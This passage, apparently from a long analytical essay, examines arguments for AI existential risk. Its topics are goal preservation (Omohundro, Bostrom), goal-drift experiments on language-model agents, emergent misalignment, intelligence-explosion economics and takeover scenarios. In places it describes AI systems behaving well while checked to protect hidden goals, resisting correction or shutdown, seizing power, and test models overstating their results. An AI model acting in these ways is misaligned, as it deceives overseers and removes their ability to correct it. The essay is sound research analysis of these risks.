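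In response to distrust of such numbers, Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that decision-makers have to use rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He adds that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Roughly one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of a technology that could end humanity. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

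An objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a tiny chance of ruin. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust those estimates, so this answer cannot persuade somebody who shares their doubts.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a narrower argument in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, and that extinction is just one of many distant possibilities. Alexander objects that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect safety. If an enormous alien spaceship approached the Earth, people could list a hundred possible reasons for its visit, but a long list would not make the aliens less likely to be hostile. He also shows that past cases can easily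 support opposite conclusions. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but he argues that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.

Alexander would assign 50% to any statement we know nothing about. This rule has the same weakness he finds in Cowen's argument, because the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, as Grossi's figures show. But his objection to treating ignorance as evidence of safety does not depend on the rule.

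Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They place the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict AI development, while Price places it on those who dismiss the danger. Some decisions can avoid this dispute because they do not require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose the only candidates are the optimistic model, with its 0.1% risk, and the pessimistic one, with its 50%. A precaution with small drawbacks that is worth taking if the overall risk exceeds 1% requires only about 2% confidence in the pessimistic model. A restriction with very large drawbacks that is justified only above 10% requires about 20% confidence. People who disagree about whether their confidence in the pessimistic model should be 5% or 15% can still agree to take the precaution and reject the restriction.

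## How much depends on AI systems keeping their goals?

Bostrom and MIRI both assume that a misaligned superintelligence would keep its goals. Omohundro (2008) gave the standard argument for this in *The basic AI drives*, concluding that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification.

Suppose an AI system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it expects to make a million over the next ten years. If its developers changed its goal to baking cakes, it might make only a thousand paperclips. That future is far worse by its current goal, so it has a reason to stop them. Comparing the two futures is enough to give it this reason, even if it has no fear of change or attachment to paperclips. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies the same reasoning to a chess robot, which would resist being given the additional goal of playing checkers because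 it would then play less chess.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limited the argument to final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake. A system whose final goal is to make paperclips would still drop a plan to buy steel if it found cheaper wire. Bostrom thought that for software, keeping final goals was in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program can leave its work to a copy of itself, but this only helps if the copy has the same goals.

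### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the system's goals concern the future. A system whose only goal is to answer the current question has no reason to protect its goals from later change. This assumption is becoming more plausible as companies build agents for increasingly long projects, but a goal of finishing a project by Friday is still very different from a goal with no end date.

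The system also has to judge the future in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied imaginary agents that could rewrite their own goals at any moment. Such an agent tries to get the highest expected total of

*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

where each *u* is a score from 0 to 1 for how well things are going at that step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less the later steps count. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent will leave its goals alone if it foresees how a change would affect its later actions and uses its present goals to work out every score.

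Not every design gives an agent a reason to keep its goals. An agent that ignores the effects of changing itself has no reason to avoid a harmful change. An agent that scores each step by whatever goals it will have at the time has a reason to switch to easier ones. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own score permanently to 1. The program no longer needs to play chess, but it does need to stop anyone from reversing the change. So a system that abandons its original goal may still resist correction.

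Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to judge the future by its present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. In an example from an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unpainted, but by the second day she no longer wants to paint it. A critic replied that she makes her mistake earlier, while she still wants a blue wall, by deciding not to do something necessary for getting one.

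The critic is right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue regardless of what they will want tomorrow. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors accepted that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons, for example because developers had built them to care about the future in this way. The objection therefore weakens the claim that any rational system would protect its goals, but has little bearing on the systems people will build.

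A system must also know that a change to its goals is coming and be able to prevent it without giving up too much. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Resisting developers could fail to be worthwhile for the same reasons. *Rational agents have universal drives* acknowledges that a system might agree to a partial change of goals if the alternative were being shut down, and that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a company's products.

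Bostrom listed further exceptions. A system might change its goals to win other people's trust, to satisfy or frustrate their preferences about its goals, or because one of its goals is to become a different kind of agent. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argued that bargaining could give advanced systems a general reason to modify their goals. In a very competitive environment, they might all end up with nearly the same goals. Their goals would then be less stable, but they could find it easier to act together against people.

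### Would an advanced AI have consistent goals?

The argument also assumes that the system has a definite goal to protect. One defence is that inconsistent agents are easy to exploit. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it has B, it will pay a penny to swap it for A, another penny to swap A for C, and another to swap C for B. It then has B again and is three pence poorer. Competent systems should avoid such losses. An agent whose preferences satisfy four mathematical conditions will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

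Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects this argument because nobody has shown that violating continuity, one of the four conditions, leads to a guaranteed loss. Continuity requires an agent to give up something good for a gamble on something better if the odds are favourable enough. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of a bad outcome. That is strange, but avoiding the risk may be worth a penny.

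Bales also doubts that advanced systems would eliminate every inconsistency. An inconsistency does no harm unless somebody notices it and can exploit it, and lying is usually an easier way to swindle someone. Checking every preference against every other would also take an enormous amount of computation. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the circular preferences described above even when each director is consistent.

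An AI system with inconsistent preferences might have reason not to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might spend resources to replace C with A, which the original system would consider a change for the worse. A system that protects its existing goals can therefore end up protecting their inconsistencies too.

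Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they meet often. That may be enough for the existential argument. A company whose board sometimes votes inconsistently can still spend decades taking over a market, and a dangerous AI system would need to be consistent only about the few things that mattered to its plan.

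The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different problem in 2021. If a superintelligence is better than people in virtually every domain, it should also be better at ethical reasoning, and might see that making paperclips is not worth killing anyone for. Bostrom answers that understanding a moral argument is different from being moved by it. He uses "intelligence" here to mean only skill at predicting and planning, and a system could excel at both but still lack whatever makes people act on moral conclusions. This answer shows that an intelligent system could keep a terrible goal, but not how likely it is to do so.

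Gallow tried to measure the tendency by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Sia will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she keeps her desires, she can pick whichever she prefers. If she changes them, she will certainly pick *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one she now wants most, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires. With nine prizes instead of two, the chance rises to nine in ten.

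Gallow concludes that preserving desires is the most plausible of the goals that Bostrom thinks most intelligent systems would share. But preserving them isn't rational in every situation, and Gallow doesn't estimate how often it would be. Even an AI determined to keep its desires might find people more useful than threatening. Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence applies here too, because a system can have some reason to protect a goal without having enough reason to disempower humanity. Developers also train systems for particular tasks instead of giving them random goals, which could make the systems either safer or more resistant to changes in their goals than Gallow's model implies.

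### Training, long plans and successors

Stable goals do several different jobs in the existential argument, and a system could manage one of them without managing the others.

A misaligned goal has to survive training. The system might protect it deliberately by behaving well when its developers are checking. In experiments, models have sometimes tried to prevent training from changing their values, even when nobody told them to. But a goal can also survive because the developers never notice it, or because training doesn't affect the part of the system that produces it. In those cases, the goal survives without the system protecting it, so the case for danger doesn't need Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to preserve their goals.

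A slow takeover also requires a system to follow one plan for years. Using today's language models doesn't normally change the numbers set during training, so their trained tendencies can stay fixed. But a model's interpretation of its task can change after thousands of steps, as its own earlier actions pile up in the text it is working from. It could therefore lose track of a plan within a day, even if its underlying values stay the same.

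Finally, many systems may have to work together. Copies of one model share its tendencies, but they do not necessarily share an aim. If each copy wants power for itself, the copies are rivals. A newly trained successor is even less predictable. A misaligned system that wanted its successor to share its goals would have to work out how to put a chosen goal into a new system, which its own developers had failed to do. Until it could do that, it might itself have reasons to fear more advanced AI.

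### Do today's models keep to their goals?

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news stories and emails that pushed them towards the opposite goal without directly ordering them to change. If a model would normally put 80% of its budget into suitable companies but put in only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

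Every model drifted to some extent. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the models to pursue their assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift.

Arike and colleagues then told the models to make money for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and to switch back once the fund had grown large enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs, although in the hardest tests it occasionally failed to sell those it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Models were generally better at no longer buying unsuitable shares than at selling the ones they had.

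Simple forgetting does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When the researchers replaced the money-making stage with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, most models drifted far less. When they kept the stage but replaced the models' own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

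In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models released in 2025. Under the original pressure, all of these newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 rounds with only minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted. But when the researchers let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and then handed its fund to a newer model, several of the newer models drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably kept to the profit goal. In a harder version, where the new model took over after a long period of pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but failed to sell what their predecessor had bought.

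This is a small-scale test of whether a goal survives when one system takes over from another, and the result depended heavily on the model. Inherited drift also followed a different pattern in a simulated emergency room, where the models had to decide which patients to treat first, although the researchers ran only five simulations for each experiment in that setting.

Another of their experiments produced the opposite failure. Each model pursued profits for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, whereas a version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. A system can therefore keep an old goal despite new instructions, without any plan to protect that goal, simply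 by continuing what it was doing.

All these experiments test goals that somebody wrote into a model's instructions. A misaligned goal would more probably come from training, and drift away from instructions might be a sign that trained tendencies are stable. Arike and colleagues found that emails worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train models to have. A model that abandons its instructions to help pensioners may therefore still be acting on the values it learned in training.

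Mazeika and colleagues looked for those underlying values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tested whether one scale of values could explain the answers. The answers became more consistent as models became more capable, and the largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, shows that the preferences models express can shift when researchers change only how they present a question. Consistent answers to hypothetical questions also don't show that a model would act on those preferences during a long task. Bales points out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, so describing a model this way doesn't by itself predict anything it will do.

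Further training can alter a model's behaviour much more than its developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training such models on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. Both results suggest that today's models are fairly easy to change.

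### Aligned or misaligned, stable or unstable

Whether stable goals are dangerous depends on what the goals are.

| | Goals stay the same | Goals change |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts misaligned** | Can wait years for a chance to take power, and resists correction | May abandon a long plan, but can still do harm quickly. Correction is easier but may not last |
| **Starts aligned** | Stays safe as long as its goals still suit new situations | May become dangerous after passing its safety tests |

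An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose 10 of 100 AI systems start out misaligned, and each system has a 10% chance every year of acquiring a new goal. The table shows the average number of systems that, after ten years, have held a single misaligned goal long enough to carry out a harmful plan.

| Time the plan takes | Goals never change | Goals change, and half of new goals are misaligned | Goals change, and 1 in 20 new goals is misaligned |
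|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 27 | 6 |
| 5 years | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| 7 years | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 years | 10 | 3 | 3 |

If half of new goals are misaligned, instability makes dangerous ten-year plans rarer but dangerous two-year plans much more common, because systems that started out aligned keep becoming misaligned. If only one new goal in 20 is misaligned, instability reduces the danger from plans of every length. So anyone who finds unstable goals reassuring needs a reason to think that goals mostly change for the better. Developers might provide that reason if they watch their systems closely and retrain them often.

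Arike and colleagues describe one way a system's goals could change for the worse, which they call intrinsification. A system that seeks money or power as a means to some harmless end may come to want it for its own sake. Their switching experiment was an early test for this. The models that kept investing for profit after they should have stopped did something similar on a tiny scale, although continuing a pattern is very different from wanting power.

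The example also assumes that systems change independently. But thousands of copies of a model may run at once, and one badly chosen round of training could change them all on the same day. Developers would then face many systems with similar new tendencies, all of which had passed their safety tests before the change.

### How a weaker premise affects the conclusion

Unstable goals weaken the argument for existential catastrophe most when a takeover would take a long time. A system with a 10% chance of changing its goals each year has only a 35% chance of keeping them for ten years, so a takeover that needs a decade of hidden preparation would usually fail for this reason alone. If the takeover needs only a month, the same system has a 99% chance of keeping its goals throughout. Someone who expects AI to gain power very quickly can therefore believe that its goals are quite unstable and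 still fear an existential catastrophe.

If an AI system releases a pathogen that kills everyone, a later change in its goals won't reverse the extinction. Disempowerment is different, because a system that stopped seeking control might give some of it back, unless something else kept people out of power.

Menon and colleagues note that today's models are less able to deceive people over long periods partly because they struggle to stick to a goal. Better agents may not have this limitation, and developers have strong commercial reasons to remove it, since customers who hire an agent for a month's work want it to stay on task. Removing it would make aligned agents more dependable, but it would also make misaligned agents more dangerous.

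Serious harm hardly depends on AI systems keeping their goals. An agent can delete a company's records in an afternoon, even if its goals would have changed by the next day. Goal drift can even cause harm, as when a coding agent that is supposed to edit only a few files gradually starts changing others. Someone who thinks AI systems will have unstable goals should therefore expect fewer slow, deliberate takeovers, but has no reason to expect fewer accidents.

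## How much depends on how fast capability grows?

If an AI system takes over quickly, its goals have little time to change. People also have little time to respond, which is the main reason speed matters to the existential argument. People can recover from harm as long as they can correct a problem faster than it grows.

An invented example shows how much the growth rate can matter. Suppose a misaligned system starts with 0.1% of decisive influence, meaning control over the money, computers, weapons and official decisions that determine whose plans succeed. People need two years to detect and stop it. If its influence doubles about every 2.4 months, it doubles ten times in those two years and reaches 100%. If its influence doubles every six months, it reaches only 1.6% after four doublings. The table gives the system's final share for other combinations.

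| Time people need to stop it | Doubles every 2.4 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 years | 100% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |

Only the number of doublings matters, so stopping the system in half the time helps as much as halving its growth rate. In practice its share of influence could not keep doubling up to 100%, because less and less would be left to gain. If the ratio of its share to everyone else's doubled instead, it would hold about half of all influence after two years in the fast case, and still 1.6% in the slow case.

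An AI system's influence doesn't have to grow as fast as its capability. A system might become much better at research while nobody gives it any more money or authority, and people might use other AI systems to catch it sooner if it misbehaves. These protections would be least reliable if capability grew extremely fast. People who expect such fast growth usually do so because they think AI systems will take over the work of improving AI.

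### From Good's argument to a threshold

The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, as Thorstad recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

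An intelligence explosion would not follow if each new designer managed a smaller improvement than the last. In 2010 Chalmers addressed this problem with a "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design abilities he took to be only somewhat greater than an average person's, helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing important.

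Economists have since replaced the proportionality thesis with a number that people can try to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from a standard equation for technological progress. In simplified form,

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a fixed set of chips can do, and *R* is research effort. The number λ (lambda) is at most 1, and is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

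As long as humans do the research, better software doesn't supply more researchers. Once AI does it, doubling *A* also doubles *R*, because the same chips can do twice as much research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. The threshold is a return to research, λ/β, of 1, where doubling all the research done so far doubles the software's efficiency, and each doubling takes as long as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls growth above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration", because it would continue without adding people or chips.

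Crossing the threshold does not necessarily cause a sudden change. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency after AI takes over the research takes a year.

| β | Return to research | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 16.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 years |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.9 years |

A return of 1.2 counts as an explosion and 0.8 does not, but people would have only a little more than twice as long to prepare at 0.8 as at 1.2. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, all these times would be 12 times shorter, and even a return of 0.8 would bring a thousandfold improvement in about 17 months. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore models the initial speed-up from automating research and the distance to the limits of software, as well as the return.

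### Is AI research near the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 40 tests of AI systems. One more point on the index has taken roughly 15% more computing power, and they assume that a similar improvement in software efficiency would also add a point. Software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at about 1, which means that an extra point requires about 15% more research effort. If a model that scores one point higher also makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain offsets the extra effort and progress can accelerate.

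So far it seems to have fallen short. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

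However, the comparison depends on how fast software efficiency grows, and other estimates that they cite put that growth as high as tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the engineers' 9%.

Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result in a different way. Simple models treat research as a quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given number of chips can do on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited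 by how fast humans can do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

The human bottleneck has a simple formula. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply human research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%.

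Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The margins of error are wide, running from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the overall result mostly reflects uncertainty in measuring it. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and including it would tend to lower the 49%.

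### Could a shortage of computing power prevent an explosion?

AI researchers might come up with ideas faster than they can get the chips to test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looks for evidence of this bottleneck in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, that suggests one can replace the other.

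They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. If it is above 1, extra thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress. Their first estimate was 2.58. Their second assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the most advanced AI models of the day, which grew so fast that the experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

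An explosion looks possible under the first model. Under the second, it would require each advance to make the next one easier, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which model is right. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

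The pace of any explosion in AI capability depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one part of software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best ideas work only at large scale, an explosion would stall until companies built more data centres. Companies can pay for these with revenue from better AI, which creates another feedback loop, but building them takes much longer than changing software.

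### Reasons to expect growth to slow

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but sees little reason to expect it to become orders of magnitude more intelligent. He argues that a claim of such growth is extraordinary, so it needs correspondingly strong evidence. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his success is little evidence of how the hundredth round of self-improvement would go.

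In most fields, ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This undermines Bostrom's model of an explosion, for which he cited Moore's law as an example of progress made with roughly constant effort. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in under 18 months. But diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion by themselves. The newer models include them as β, and the dispute is about whether AI would add researchers quickly enough to compensate.

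Thorstad also warns that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous, the computation runs only ten times faster. Tadepalli's formula gives the same tenfold limit when σ is zero, that is, when extra work on one task can never make up for a shortage on another. When σ is 0.61, the limit rises to 370-fold. Real bottlenecks may therefore still allow a dramatic acceleration.

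Thorstad's argument about measurement is less convincing. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and challenges believers in an intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially. But these ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

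METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, now has a measure of the sort he asked for. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that this length rose more than a thousandfold, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the units used to measure it.

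Rapid growth can still end. A model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that friction and physical limits usually bend explosive growth into an S-shaped curve. The existential argument depends on where that curve flattens. Levelling off after 15 doublings would not have saved anyone from the misaligned system in the first example, which needed only ten.

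Thorstad's critics rely on this point. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, defends a weak version of the hypothesis alongside the strong one. They argue that the weak version is easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's objections are strong against an explosion that takes days, but much weaker against a few years of unusually fast progress.

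### The evidence in late 2026

General measures of AI capability were rising quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been growing by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of the trend. AI agents also got much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

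The results of direct tests of AI research were less dramatic. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only a few cases, but they are closer to real research than most benchmarks are.

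Even so, companies' own figures suggest that AI is contributing more to AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic study of decisions made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

AI might therefore accelerate at some tasks and not at others. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks such as software and mathematics where a computer can quickly check the answer. Messier work could lag. This would weaken the argument for expecting a takeover that depends on running an economy or winning political support, but it would be less reassuring about hacking, where a system can immediately check whether an attack has worked.

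In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between the two kinds of task. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

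If they are right, a system's influence would double much more slowly than its capability, which would make correction easier. But slow institutions could also take longer to notice a problem and agree on what to do. In the opening example, a doubling time of a year instead of six months makes no difference if people also take four years to respond instead of two. Slow adoption is also less useful against a system that can gain influence without anyone's permission, for example by breaking into computers. Resilience helps more reliably, because it shortens the response and doesn't depend on organisations adopting AI slowly.

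Forecasters still disagreed widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But even Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. We can also infer little about speed from a late date, since progress could be gradual until 2039 and then explosive.

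### Growth rate, final level and lead

Debates about an intelligence explosion often combine how fast capability grows, what level it finally reaches and how far one system leads everyone else. An argument that a misaligned system would seize power depends mainly on the lead. The system has to be far enough ahead of everyone who would resist it, including people with other AI systems, and stay ahead until they can no longer stop it.

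A high final level of capability makes such a lead possible but doesn't create one. If many systems with different goals all became superhuman together, each might keep the others in check, although people could still lose out. Fast growth isn't enough either, because if every system's resources double every month, a system with 0.1% of the total still has 0.1% a year later.

Fast growth turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. A developer six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rivals' if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The threshold for an explosion also matters. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and each relies on its own AI researchers, but the leader's software is four times as efficient. With the values used earlier, a return to research of 1.2 makes the leader's software improve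 about 15% faster than its rival's, so the gap widens. With a return of 0.8, it improves about 19% more slowly and the rival catches up.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect the gap to widen. Software is easy to copy onto every available chip, so they think self-improvement would magnify small differences until one system dominated the rest, probably quickly. That outcome depends on returns staying above the threshold and on rivals failing to steal or rediscover the leader's methods. Neither is certain, and the efficiency estimate of 1.07 is barely above the threshold.

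A system could also gain a lead without an explosion. If companies and governments gradually gave copies of one model a third of all important decisions, that share would have to double fewer than two times for the copies to control all of them. But as Thorstad points out, slower growth gives rivals more time to compete and people more time to learn, so anyone who argues that AI is an existential danger without assuming fast growth has to explain why competition and learning wouldn't erase the lead.

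## What would make the damage irreversible?

People might have too little time to prevent a disaster but thousands of years to recover from it. Anyone who argues that the harm would be permanent therefore has to explain either why everyone would die or what would stop the survivors from ever recovering.

### Would everybody die?

Even a disaster that left too few healthy people to have children would not yet be extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that concluding extinction would follow requires further assumptions about biology and technology.

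Suppose there are 1,000 isolated communities, each with only a 1% chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die is about 0.004%. But if there is a 10% chance that a single cause kills everybody, the risk of extinction is at least 10%, however many communities there are. An AI system that searched for survivors might find people on a remote island that a pathogen had missed, and industry that overheated the whole planet, as in MIRI's scenario, would kill them too.

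Extinction would be irreversible for humanity, but it might not end civilisation. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, if most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If these other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, so the case against a takeover depends on that civilisation being worse than a human one.

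### How long is never?

Let *r*₁ be the chance that people recover in the first century after a disaster, *r*₂ the chance that they recover in the second if they have not already, and so on. The chance that they have still not recovered after *N* centuries is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*_*N*)

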